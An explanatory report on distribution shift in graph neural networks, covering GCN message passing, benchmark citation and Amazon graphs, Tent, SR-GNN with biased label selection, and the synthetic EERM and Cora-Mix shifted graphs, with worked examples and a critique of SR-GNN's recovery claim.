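# Distribution shift in graph neural networks and the correction of node features at test time

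## Graph neural networks, benchmark graphs and distribution shift

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that works on a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Its most common task is node classification. For example, the nodes may be scientific papers and the edges citations. The network learns from a few papers labelled by subject, then predicts the subject of the rest from the words in each paper and the papers it links to. Accuracy tends to fall when later papers differ from the ones the network learned from, a difference called distribution shift. One remedy is to leave the trained network unchanged and adjust the node features, the numbers that describe each paper, before they enter it. Whether this can work depends on how the shift changes when the network mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours.

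### Message passing and the GCN layer

Two matrices describe the graph. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature. In a citation graph, a column usually stands for a word, and a 1 in row i means that paper i contains that word. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. In *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add a matrix Y of labels and write the graph as (X, A, Y). In node classification, the network receives all of X and A but only a few rows of Y.

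Almost all the networks relevant here combine X and A by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) described the general scheme in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, noting that at least eight existing models were variations on it. In each round, a node collects one message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes its new representation from its old one and the sum. They wanted to predict the properties of molecules, but the scheme is now used well beyond chemistry, and *On the Sheafification of Higher-Order Message Passing* (2025) still describes graph learning as operating largely within it.

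The simplest widely used instance is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

H' = σ(ÂHW)

where

- H holds the current representations, one row per node. In the first layer H is simply X.
- W is a matrix of trained weights. The same W acts on every node and turns its row into a new row, usually of a different length.
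- Â is the adjacency matrix after two changes. Each node gets an extra edge to itself, and then the entry for nodes i and j becomes 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of edges at node i with the extra one included.
- σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.
- H' holds the new representations, which go into the next layer.

Row i of ÂH is thus a weighted sum of node i's own representation and its neighbours'. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so information travels two steps along the edges, and ended with a softmax, which turns each node's final row into probabilities over the classes. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labelled nodes' correct classes more probable, with no term in the objective for distribution shift. In result tables, a network trained this way with no added defence is usually labelled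 ERM (empirical risk minimisation). In this report, it is the unadapted model.

Other networks differ mainly in how they weigh the neighbours. GAT learns attention weights, so that some neighbours count more than others. GraphSAGE was designed for unseen nodes and offers several ways of pooling the neighbourhood. APPNP runs each node's features through an ordinary neural network, then spreads the results over the graph. Any of these can serve as the backbone, the network that a correction method is applied to.

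### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If a node has three neighbours and each of them also has three, d is 4 for all four nodes, counting self-loops. Each nonzero entry in the node's row of Â is then 1/√(4·4) = 1/4, so the layer averages the features of the node and its three neighbours before applying W.

Suppose that one feature is 0.4 higher on every node at test time. An average of four node values, each weighted 1/4, then rises by 4 × ¼ × 0.4 = 0.4. Suppose instead that each node's value has an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1. Averaging reduces the error variance to 4 × (¼)² = ¼. A second round of averaging reduces it to about 0.13 if the neighbourhoods do not overlap, but would leave the common shift at 0.4.

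Averaging over neighbours partly cancels random errors, because they point in different directions, but it does not cancel a systematic shift, which points the same way everywhere. In a graph whose features are 0s and 1s, a shift of 0.4 could mean that a word occurs in 10% of the training papers and 50% of the test papers. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the new frequency but does not restore the old one, which W was fitted to.

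The example simplifies real graphs in two ways. First, errors on linked nodes are often correlated, since papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two of the four errors, the variance falls only to 0.625. Second, Â gives a true average only where all the degrees match. For a hub with 99 neighbours that have three neighbours each, the weights add up to 4.96, so a common shift of 0.4 becomes nearly 2 (the useful signal grows by the same factor). A graph step can therefore alter a shift as well as pass it on. In *Shift-Robust GNNs*, which deals with a biased choice of labelled nodes, Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021) similarly note that multiplying by the normalised adjacency matrix changes the distribution of the hidden representations, beyond any difference in the features themselves.

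### Homophily and the kinds of shift

Averaging over neighbours helps classify a node only if the neighbours carry information about its class. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have the same label, measured here as the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. Kipf and Welling were wary of explicitly assuming homophily, because an edge need not mean that two nodes are similar, but a layer that averages neighbours benefits from it.

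Suppose a feature is +1 for papers of class P and −1 for papers of class Q, and a node of class P has three neighbours. The feature's average over the node and its neighbours is +1 if all three neighbours are in class P, 0.5 if two are, 0 if one is, and −0.5 if none are.

Suppose a network is trained on a graph where neighbours always share a class, then tested on one where they never do. Every node of class P now has an average of −0.5 and every node of class Q has +0.5, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average gets every node wrong, although no node's features have changed.

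In general, a distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), differs between training and testing. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X), either factor can differ, and on a graph the distribution of edges can differ too.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between training and test, but the relation between input and label stays the same. In a citation graph, for example, the training papers might come from the 1990s and the test papers from the 2010s. Word frequencies would differ between the two sets, but a paper with given contents would still get the same subject label.

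*Concept shift* changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, the curators of the collection might move papers on the mathematics of neural networks from "neural networks" to "theory". Papers with the same words would then have a different label.

*Structure shift* changes the pattern of connections. In a citation graph, recent papers may have long reference lists and few incoming citations, which changes how many neighbours nodes have. A field may also begin to cite neighbouring fields more than itself, which lowers homophily.

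Wu and colleagues add that the mix of labels can shift, for instance when one subject grows faster than the others. Real shifts will often combine several of these types, and the types are harder to separate on a graph than they seem. In the example with P and Q, only the edges change, yet for the classifier this is a concept shift, because the same averaged value now goes with the opposite label. Zhu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the relation between the final hidden representation and the label is the same in training and testing, so that only a change in the representations has to be corrected. That assumption is reasonable in their setting, where training and test nodes belong to one graph, but it is much stronger across graphs with different citation patterns.

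### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments in this field use the same five graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations, treated as undirected. Cora covers machine learning, and *Cora readme* (Grimal, 2012) lists its classes: neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods. Citeseer sorts its papers into six classes. In both graphs, each feature is 1 if a particular dictionary word appears in the paper and 0 if it does not. According to LINQS, the research group that distributes the data, Pubmed's papers all concern diabetes and fall into three classes: experimental diabetes, type 1 and type 2. Pubmed's features are TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in the paper and rare in the collection.

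*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) introduced Amazon-Photo and Amazon-Computers, which are parts of a larger graph of Amazon purchases. Each node is a product, and an edge connects two products that customers frequently buy together. A node's features record the words in the product's reviews, and its label is the product category.

The counts below come from Kipf and Welling for the citation graphs and from *Feature propagation as self-supervision signals on graphs* (Pina and Vilaplana, 2023) for the Amazon graphs. The last column is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

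| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Neighbours per node (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | 7,650 | 119,081 | 745 | 8 | 31 |
| Amazon-Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 | 36 |

Other papers give different sizes for graphs with the same names. Shchur and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which leaves 13,381 nodes of Amazon-Computers, 7,487 of Amazon-Photo and 2,110 of Citeseer. More than a third of Citeseer's nodes lie outside that component and cannot exchange messages with it. Older descriptions of Citeseer count 15 fewer papers, 3,312 in total. According to the dataset entry *CiteSeer*, some papers appear in the citation table without any content, which may explain the difference.

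In the averaging example, independent noise should mostly vanish for a typical Amazon node, which has about thirty neighbours (last column), but less so for a typical Citeseer node, which has fewer than three. A shift shared by all nodes remains after averaging in all five graphs.

The graphs carry a lot of information about the labels. On Cora, Shchur and colleagues measured 58.2% accuracy for a neural network that ignores the edges and 74.4% for label propagation, which ignores the features and spreads the known labels along the edges. Label propagation could not reach that accuracy without strong homophily. The GCN, which uses both features and edges, reached 81.5%. On Amazon-Computers, the GCN reached 82.6% and the neural network that ignores the edges reached 44.9%. That gap probably overstates the graph's contribution, since Shchur and colleagues had tuned every model on Cora and Citeseer,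 and plain logistic regression, which also ignores the edges, reached 64.1%.

### Splits, and where the test nodes are

Nearly everyone working with the citation graphs starts from the split in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* by Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016). They drew 20 labelled nodes per class at random for training and 1,000 nodes for testing. Kipf and Welling added 500 validation nodes for choosing settings such as the number of hidden units. Twenty nodes per class gives 140 training labels on Cora, 120 on Citeseer and 60 on Pubmed, where only 0.3% of the graph is labelled. With so few labels, a different random split can change how the models rank.

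The Amazon graphs have no official split. Shchur and colleagues again trained on 20 nodes per class, which gives 200 labels on Amazon-Computers. Pina and Vilaplana trained on a random 10% of the nodes, or nearly 1,400 labels on the same graph, so accuracies from the two set-ups are not comparable.

A bigger difference is whether the test nodes belong to the training graph. In *transductive* testing they do. Their labels are hidden, but their features and edges are in X and A, and they send messages to the labelled nodes throughout training. In *inductive* testing the test nodes are absent during training. They may later join the same graph or form a new one, as in the protein benchmark PPI, which has 20 graphs for training, 2 for validation and 2 for testing. A trained GCN can take the X and A of a new graph with the same feature columns because the size of W depends on the number of features,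 not the number of nodes.

Access to the test nodes during training can improve results considerably, but it does not always help. Yang and colleagues built their own method, which is not a GCN, in an inductive version and a transductive version that sees the test nodes during training. On Cora, the transductive version scored 75.7% and the inductive version 61.2%. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the inductive version scored slightly higher.

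If the test nodes share a graph with the training nodes, a correction method can use the labelled nodes as a reference for what the features should look like. On a new graph, all the features may have shifted together, and without access to the training data, the trained network is the only source of information about the old distribution.

### Four places to intervene

The formula H' = σ(ÂHW) shows where a defence can act.

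The first option is to change how W is learned. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the hidden representations of the labelled nodes and those of an unbiased sample from the rest of the graph. The drawback is that this requires unlabelled data from the test distribution during training, or at least a good guess about the shift to come.

The remaining options are all forms of test-time adaptation, which uses unlabelled test data after training has finished. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) give practical reasons for this approach. A model's owner may distribute it without its training data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or preserve profit. Even when those data are available, reprocessing them at test time may take too much computation.

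One option is to adapt the model's weights W on the test data. Another is feature correction, which keeps W fixed and changes the input node features X. Some methods also change the adjacency matrix A. Wu and colleagues classify this approach as "test-time graph transformation". A third option keeps both W and X fixed and adds a correction to H, the hidden representations between layers.

Correcting X and correcting H have different effects because of message passing. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, raising that node's feature alone by 0.4 raises its own average by 0.1 and each neighbour's average by the same amount. An input correction therefore affects other nodes too, so a method has to choose the corrections for all nodes jointly. A correction added after the last multiplication by Â affects only the node that receives it, but by then the features have mixed and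 an error that began on one node has spread to others.

### Tent, the usual weight-changing baseline

Researchers usually compare feature correction with Tent, a method that changes the weights. Tent comes from image recognition, where *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes it as a pioneering approach with many successors.

Tent measures success without labels by using the entropy of the network's predictions, −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability given to class c. With three classes, as on Pubmed, a prediction of one third for each class has entropy 1.10 (using natural logarithms), and a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has entropy 0.39. Confident predictions are generally more often right, so Tent minimises entropy in the hope of reducing errors. A quantity minimised for this purpose is called a surrogate loss, and feature-correction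 methods also need one.

Tent changes parameters in the batch-normalisation layers, which many networks place between their other layers to keep the scale of the hidden values steady. For each hidden channel x, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation s, and then applies a trained scale γ and shift β, giving γ(x − μ)/s + β. The values of μ and s normally come from training, but Tent computes new ones from the current batch of test data. It then makes predictions, calculates how their entropy changes with γ and β, and adjusts both slightly to lower it. The update takes effect from the next batch. All other parameters stay fixed, and γ and β make up less than 1% of the total.

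The method adapts on batches with shared parameters because, given a single test point, it could reach zero entropy by putting all probability on the class that was already most probable. It also updates only some of the weights. When Wang and colleagues let it update all of them, it never beat the unadapted model.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with artificial corruptions such as noise, the unadapted model misclassified 40.8% at the highest severity. Recomputing μ and s alone reduced the error to 17.3%, and adding the entropy step reduced it to 14.3%. Most of the gain came from re-estimation, and the averaging example suggests why. If a hidden channel has risen by 0.4 on every node, the new mean is also 0.4 higher, and subtracting it removes the shift completely. This works only for a shift that everything in the batch shares. If only half the nodes rise by 0.4, the mean rises by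 0.2, and subtracting it leaves the shifted nodes 0.2 too high and the others 0.2 too low.

The evidence for the entropy step is weaker. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss. On a hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that trained on both kinds of image together reduced it to 38.7%. Making a network more confident does little good when most of its predictions are wrong. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, notes that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate during adaptation. To address this, EATA, a successor to Tent, adapts only on test samples whose entropy is already low.

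Tent also cannot be applied directly to Kipf and Welling's two-layer GCN, which has no batch normalisation for it to adjust. The experimenter must add such a layer before training. Wang and colleagues regarded the choice of which parameters to adapt as unsettled. In their discussion, they suggested that adapting the input might be a more general alternative, using the network's gradients to determine how to change it.

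## Biased choice of labelled nodes in citation graphs

A graph neural network can lose accuracy when only the choice of labelled training nodes changes. In *Shift-Robust GNNs*, Zhu and colleagues tested this on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, keeping the features, edges, labels and test nodes fixed. A GCN lost between 8 and 19 points of accuracy when the labelled nodes came from a few small neighbourhoods instead of from all over the graph.

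Clustered labels are common outside benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues give the example of spam detection, where often less than 1% of accounts are abusive. Labelling accounts at random would find very few abusers, so analysts choose which accounts to label, and the accounts they choose tend to be similar.

### Personalised PageRank and the sampler

To produce clustered labels on demand, Zhu and colleagues measured how near two nodes are using personalised PageRank. In this method, a walker starts from a chosen node, the seed. At each step the walker jumps back to the seed with probability α and otherwise follows a random edge. A node's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

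Take three papers in a line, A–B–C, with A as the seed. At α = 0.5 the scores are 0.58 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.08 for C. At α = 0.1, the value in the main experiment, they are 0.31, 0.47 and 0.21, because the walker now takes nine steps on average between jumps and wanders further. In matrix form, the scores for a seed x are

π = α(I − (1 − α)Â)⁻¹ iₓ

where iₓ is a vector with a 1 for the seed and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix and Â is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN layer. (Because of Â's self-loops and degree scaling, the scores differ a little from the walker's shares of time.) The formula comes from Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, the paper that introduced APPNP. That network uses these scores to spread its predictions, so the influence of one node on another is proportional to the score between them. Two labelled nodes that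 score highly for each other therefore give the network much the same information.

The sampler works through the classes one at a time:

1. Set a quota of training nodes for the class.
2. Pick a random node of that class as the seed and find the 100 nodes with the highest scores.
3. If fewer than 100 nodes have a score above zero, drop the seed and pick another.
4. Otherwise, add the seed and those of its near neighbours that share its class to the training set.
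5. Repeat from step 2 until the class has its quota.

With the usual quota of 20 labels, a single seed can supply all the training papers for a class, which would then all come from one part of the graph. Step 3 also prevents any fragment of fewer than 100 papers from supplying labels. This probably matters on Citeseer, where many papers lie outside the largest connected component. The quotas control the mix of classes in the training set, so the damage does not come from overrepresenting one subject.

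### How much accuracy the networks lost

Zhu and colleagues used Kipf and Welling's validation and test nodes throughout and drew both random and clustered training sets from the remaining nodes. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each node has exactly one label.

| Training labels for the GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.8 | 70.3 | 79.8 |
| Clustered | 67.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
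| Points lost | 13.2 | 7.6 | 19.2 |

With clustered labels, GAT did worse than the GCN on all three graphs (58.4 on Cora), and APPNP did better (71.3, 63.4 and 63.4). The drop was smaller on ogb-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, where the GCN lost 6.7 points with 1% of the nodes labelled and 3.8 points with 5%.

A method called DGI learns node representations from the whole graph without labels, then fits a logistic regression to the labelled nodes. A biased choice of labelled nodes can therefore affect only the regression, yet DGI still lost 8.9 points on Cora, 8.2 on Citeseer and 19.6 on Pubmed. Good representations are evidently not enough if the classifier is trained on nodes from only a few parts of the graph.

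Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. They assume that nodes with similar neighbourhood-averaged features have similar chances of belonging to each class. Under this and some more technical assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the error for any group of test nodes. The bound grows with the distance, in averaged features, from the group to the nearest labelled nodes. They then trained networks on 20 random labels per class and sorted the test nodes into five equal groups by that distance. Accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for GCN, GAT, APPNP and SGC (a simplified GCN) on all three citation graphs, except for APPNP on Cora. Sorting by the number of steps to the nearest labelled node gave a similar trend, while sorting by degree or other measures of centrality mostly showed no trend. When the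 labels are clustered, much more of the graph is far from any labelled node.

The effect also appears when training nodes are chosen without PageRank. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, favoured training nodes with an above-average share of neighbours from other classes, picking them with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. GCN and GAT lost accuracy at each step. Bias in locality may still be especially harmful. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) compares splits by popularity, local density and locality, measured by personalised PageRank, and the locality splits were the hardest for graph models.

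### Central moment discrepancy

To measure how unrepresentative a set of labelled nodes is, Zhu and colleagues compared hidden representations: those of the labelled nodes and those of the graph at large, both from the network's last hidden layer. Their yardstick was central moment discrepancy (CMD), which Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*. For two samples P and Q with values between a and b,

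CMD = ‖E(P) − E(Q)‖ / (b − a) + Σₖ ‖cₖ(P) − cₖ(Q)‖ / (b − a)ᵏ, with k = 2, 3, 4, …

where

- E(P) is the vector of means, one for each hidden channel.
- cₖ(P) is the vector of k-th central moments. For each channel, this is the average of (value − mean)ᵏ, so c₂ is the variance and c₃ reflects skew.
- ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.

Suppose one channel has values between 0 and 1. Four nodes drawn at random have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four labelled nodes from one neighbourhood have 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The means are 0.5 and 0.7, so the first term of CMD is 0.2. The variances are 0.05 and 0.01, so the second term is 0.04. The third and fifth terms are zero because both samples are symmetric, and the fourth is 0.004. The total is 0.244, mostly from the difference in means. Zhu and colleagues use moments up to the fifth, and they found that the first alone can work well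 when CMD is used as a training penalty.

For each graph, they drew 100 clustered training sets, trained a GCN on each, and plotted accuracy against CMD. On all three graphs, accuracy fell as CMD grew. Perozzi and Zhu (2022), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks*, describe the correlation on Pubmed as strong.

A correlation across training sets does not prove that reducing CMD would restore accuracy. CMD can also miss differences between samples, because in practice it compares one channel at a time. For example, a sample with the two-channel values (0, 0) and (1, 1) has the same means and variances as one with (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the CMD between them is zero although they share no point. CMD also predicts accuracy poorly across different networks. When Zhu and colleagues added layers to the GCN, CMD rose steeply on every graph, but accuracy on Pubmed also rose at first.

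Other distances may track accuracy better. *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by largely the same team, tested a transport distance, the smallest total mismatch when the labels of training nodes are paired with the network's predictions on test nodes. It tracked test performance more closely than CMD did on synthetic graphs and on Pubmed. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader idea that distance between representations predicts accuracy. It derives an error bound from transport distances between training and test nodes of the same class. The bound correlated with the gap between training and test error across nine datasets and five architectures, though the splits were random, not clustered.

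Self-training, in which a network treats some of its own predictions as extra labels, does not necessarily help. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Distribution Consistency based Self-Training for Graph Neural Networks with Sparse Labels*, built clustered labels on Cora in the same way and found that two established self-training methods did not remove the shift. They argue that the nodes with confident predictions are mostly close to those already labelled.

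### The discrepancy penalty and instance reweighting

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Shift-Robust GNN or SR-GNN, has two parts, and both act during training. The first is the penalty on the distance between hidden representations, with CMD as the distance:

loss = classification error on the labelled nodes + λ · CMD(Z_train, Z_random)

Z_train comes from the labelled nodes, and Z_random comes from a random sample of the same size, whose labels the method does not need. With λ = 1, training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the labelled nodes correctly and gives them representations that look typical of the graph.

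This is not enough for APPNP, because the step that spreads its predictions over the graph has no trainable weights, so no penalty can train that step to compensate for bias that comes from the graph. The second part of SR-GNN therefore gives each labelled node i a weight βᵢ in the classification error. It chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the labelled nodes' PageRank vectors resembles the average for a random sample. The comparison uses a kernel, a similarity function that captures more than the plain means. Suppose that three of four labelled nodes come from one half of the graph and the fourth from the other. Weights of ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ and 2 give each half a total of 2. A lower limit of 0.2 on each weight stops the method from almost entirely discarding any node, and the total weight of each class stays the same. Reweighting cannot help with a region that has no labelled nodes.

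All the rows below use APPNP and clustered labels.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, unadapted | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Penalty only | 72.1 | 63.9 | 69.4 |
| Reweighting only | 72.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Both (SR-GNN) | 73.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Most of SR-GNN's improvement comes from the penalty on Pubmed and from reweighting on Citeseer. SR-GNN also beat APPNP when Zhu and colleagues varied the sampler's α from 0.05 to 0.3.

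### Does SR-GNN remove 40% of the damage?

According to the abstract, SR-GNN addresses "at least ~40% of the negative effects" of biased training data. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure overstates the method's benefit because it compares SR-GNN, which is built on APPNP, with a plain GCN. On Cora, the GCN lost 13.2 points and SR-GNN lost 7.3, a recovery of 45%. Replacing the GCN with unadapted APPNP already recovers 3.7 of those 13.2 points.

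Comparing each network with and without the remedy is fairer. SR-GCN is a GCN with the penalty, and SR-DGI is DGI with reweighting. Each percentage is the share of the lost points that the remedy recovered.

| Comparison | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-GNN against GCN (as in the claim) | 45% | 58% | 56% |
| SR-GNN against APPNP | 23% | 54% | 48% |
| SR-GCN against GCN | 15% | 26% | 33% |
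| SR-DGI against DGI | 29% | 39% | 20% |

With the backbone held fixed, only APPNP on Citeseer and Pubmed recovers more than 40% of the performance lost to the biased choice of labelled nodes. On Cora, SR-GCN recovers 2 of the 13.2 points that the GCN loses.

Even the APPNP row probably overstates the recovered share a little. Zhu and colleagues measured every loss in their main results from the GCN's score with randomly chosen labelled nodes, and they don't report APPNP's score with such nodes. Klicpera and colleagues found that APPNP beat the GCN by about one point on Pubmed and by 1.7 points on a different version of Cora. If APPNP had the same leads in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it lost more than the 9.5 and 16.4 points used in the calculation, and the recovered shares drop to about 20% on Cora and 45% on Pubmed.

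The figures also vary with the random seed. On their code page, Zhu and colleagues report a rerun with newly drawn clustered labels, in which SR-GNN beat APPNP by 2.8 points on Cora, 3.5 on Citeseer and 4.7 on Pubmed, making the recovered shares roughly 29%, 53% and 34%. In a separate comparison, with λ tuned for each graph, the penalty did better on the GCN than in the table, with shares of about 22%, 33% and 40%. Later papers report still other scores for SR-GNN. The remedy helped every network on every graph, but "at least 40%" is too high as a general figure. Perozzi and Zhu later summarised the benefit as 30–40%.

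The penalty also relies on the assumption that a given hidden representation goes with the same label everywhere in the graph. Zhu and colleagues (2023) show how message passing can violate this assumption. In their model, two classes have average features −μ and μ, and nodes link with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. One GCN layer without trained weights moves the class averages to −μ(p − q)/(p + q) and μ(p − q)/(p + q). If p and q change between training and testing, the averages move, and if q becomes larger than p, they switch signs, as in the earlier example with classes P and Q.

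The same paper describes this problem as small when only the choice of labels is biased. Even so, training APPNP to reduce both the transport cost and the distance between representations gave scores of 72.6 on Cora, 65.6 on Citeseer and 73.0 on Pubmed. The paper compares these scores with those of each half of SR-GNN separately. The complete SR-GNN scores higher on Cora and Citeseer, but not on Pubmed.

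All these remedies require retraining. Feature correction is an awkward fit for this shift, because the test features are the same as in training and the errors come from weights fitted to unrepresentative nodes. In *FRGNN*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless try to counter the shift at test time by replacing the features of the labelled nodes.

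## Shifted versions of Cora and the Amazon graphs

Choosing which nodes to label in a biased way does not change their features. To test a defence that works on features, researchers need training and test nodes whose inputs differ, but the standard versions of Cora and the Amazon graphs have no natural attribute to split on, such as publication date. Researchers therefore create the shift themselves. Some add artificial features that relate to the labels differently in training and testing. Others leave the graph unchanged, rank its nodes by some property, and train on one end of the ranking.

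### The ten EERM graphs

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, built versions of Cora and Amazon-Photo that later papers, including several on feature correction, have reused. Their recipe is the same for both graphs:

1. Feed the original features X₁ and the edges to a graph neural network with random, untrained weights. The class with the highest output becomes the node's new label.
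2. Feed the new labels and an environment number to a second random network. Its outputs are extra features, X₂.
3. Put the two sets of columns side by side, so that each node has the features [X₁, X₂].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten environment numbers. Train on one of the resulting graphs, validate on another and test on the remaining eight.

The ten graphs share their nodes (papers or products), edges, original features and labels, and differ only in X₂. Within each graph, X₂ helps predict the label, but its relationship to the label depends on the environment number, so X₂ is a *spurious* feature. A network that ignored X₂ would make the same predictions on all ten graphs, and its test accuracy would equal its accuracy on the training graph. The experiment therefore measures how much a network relies on X₂.

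X₁ and the edges completely determine the label, so the relation between the full input and the label never changes. By the strict definition, this is covariate shift. But for a network that has learned to predict the label from X₂, it acts as concept shift, because the same X₂ can occur with a different label in another graph.

The environment number is the same on every node, which matters for feature correction. Wu and colleagues generated their main data with GCNs and repeated the experiment with GAT and with SGC, the simplified GCN, which has no non-linear steps between its rounds of averaging. With k rounds, SGC gives

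X₂ = Âᵏ[Y, e]W

where Y holds the new labels and e is a column that repeats the environment number. Changing the environment then adds nearly the same vector to every node's X₂ (exactly the same where all degrees match). Subtracting one vector from all the nodes could remove such a shift. With a GCN or GAT as the generator, the change also depends on the labels around each node, and a single vector would remove only part of it.

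### Labels that are not subjects or categories

The new labels are unrelated to the papers' subjects or the products' categories. Cora has seven subjects and Amazon-Photo has eight categories, but Wu and colleagues list ten classes for each, as do Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*.

An accuracy above 90% on the EERM version of Amazon-Photo is not evidence that a network can sort products under distribution shift. It means that the network agrees with a random network on more than nine nodes in ten, whereas on the original dataset it would mean that the network puts more than nine products in ten into the right category. Real labels include mistakes and borderline cases that no classifier can get right, but a large enough GCN with the right weights could reproduce another GCN's output perfectly. The recipe also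 doesn't keep the ten classes equal in size. If the random network put 60% of the nodes into one class, a classifier that always chose that class would score 60%.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the unadapted GCN averaged 68.2% on the eight Cora test graphs and 88.6% on the eight Photo graphs. Their training method, GRM, replaces each node's neighbourhood with a generated version meant to leave out spurious information. GRM averaged 81.2% on Cora and 92.7% on Photo.

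Averages over the eight graphs can hide large differences between them. MMD, an older general-purpose method in the same comparison, scored 86.2% on one Cora test graph and 52.4% on another. The two graphs have the same nodes, edges, original features and labels, so the 34-point difference is due entirely to X₂.

### Why ordinary training uses spurious features

Wu and colleagues explain the problem with a small linear model. Each node has two features. Its label y is the neighbourhood average of x₁ plus some noise. Its second feature x₂ is the neighbourhood average of y, plus more noise, plus a term that varies between environments with standard deviation σ. The safest predictor for a new environment gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. Minimising the average error gives instead

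weight on x₁ = (1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²), weight on x₂ = 1/(2 + σ²)

With σ = 1 the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. The second feature gets a nonzero weight because it carries information about the noise in y, which x₁ does not contain. With σ = 3 its weight falls to 1/11. Ordinary training thus relies most on a spurious feature when that feature has varied little across the training data. The Cora and Photo experiments use only one training graph, so the spurious feature has not varied at all.

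Their remedy, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), makes up artificial environments during training. Several generators each add and delete edges in the training graph, and the network is trained on all the edited versions to minimise

variance of the losses + β · mean of the losses

Meanwhile, the generators learn edits that make the variance as large as possible. With β = 2, the value for Cora and Photo, losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 on three edited graphs have a variance of 0.14 and a mean of 0.5, so the EERM objective is 0.14 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.14. Losses of 0.55 on all three graphs give a lower objective, 1.10, although their mean is higher. The generators change only edges, while the shift in these experiments is in the features, so the artificial environments resemble the test environments only indirectly. Like SR-GNN, EERM requires retraining.

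EERM beat ordinary training on both graphs. To find out why, Wu and colleagues removed X₂ when making predictions on the training graph. The network from ordinary training lost much more accuracy than the one from EERM, which is good evidence that it had been using X₂. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the network was never trained on inputs with columns removed.

Accuracy varied less on Photo than on Cora, both within one test graph and between test graphs. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the neighbours' original features help prediction on Cora but add almost nothing on Photo, which makes it easier for a network to distinguish useful features from spurious ones on Photo. They did not measure how much the neighbours' features add on Photo, and it would be surprising if they added almost nothing on Amazon graphs in general, because Shchur and colleagues found that a GCN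 scored 18 points higher on Amazon-Computers than logistic regression, which ignores the edges. Another reason for doubt is that the new labels come from a network that averages over neighbours.

### Cora-Mix and the strength of the shift

Placing X₂ beside X₁ gives no simple way to make the shift stronger or weaker. Wang and colleagues therefore built Cora-Mix, in which the two sets of features have the same number of columns and are blended:

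X = (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂

They call the weight b the bias ratio. The rest of the set-up follows EERM, with one training graph, one validation graph and eight test graphs.

Every method lost accuracy as b rose, most steeply between 0 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a small share of spurious features can harm all the methods. GRM remained more accurate than the others, especially for b between 0.5 and 0.9.

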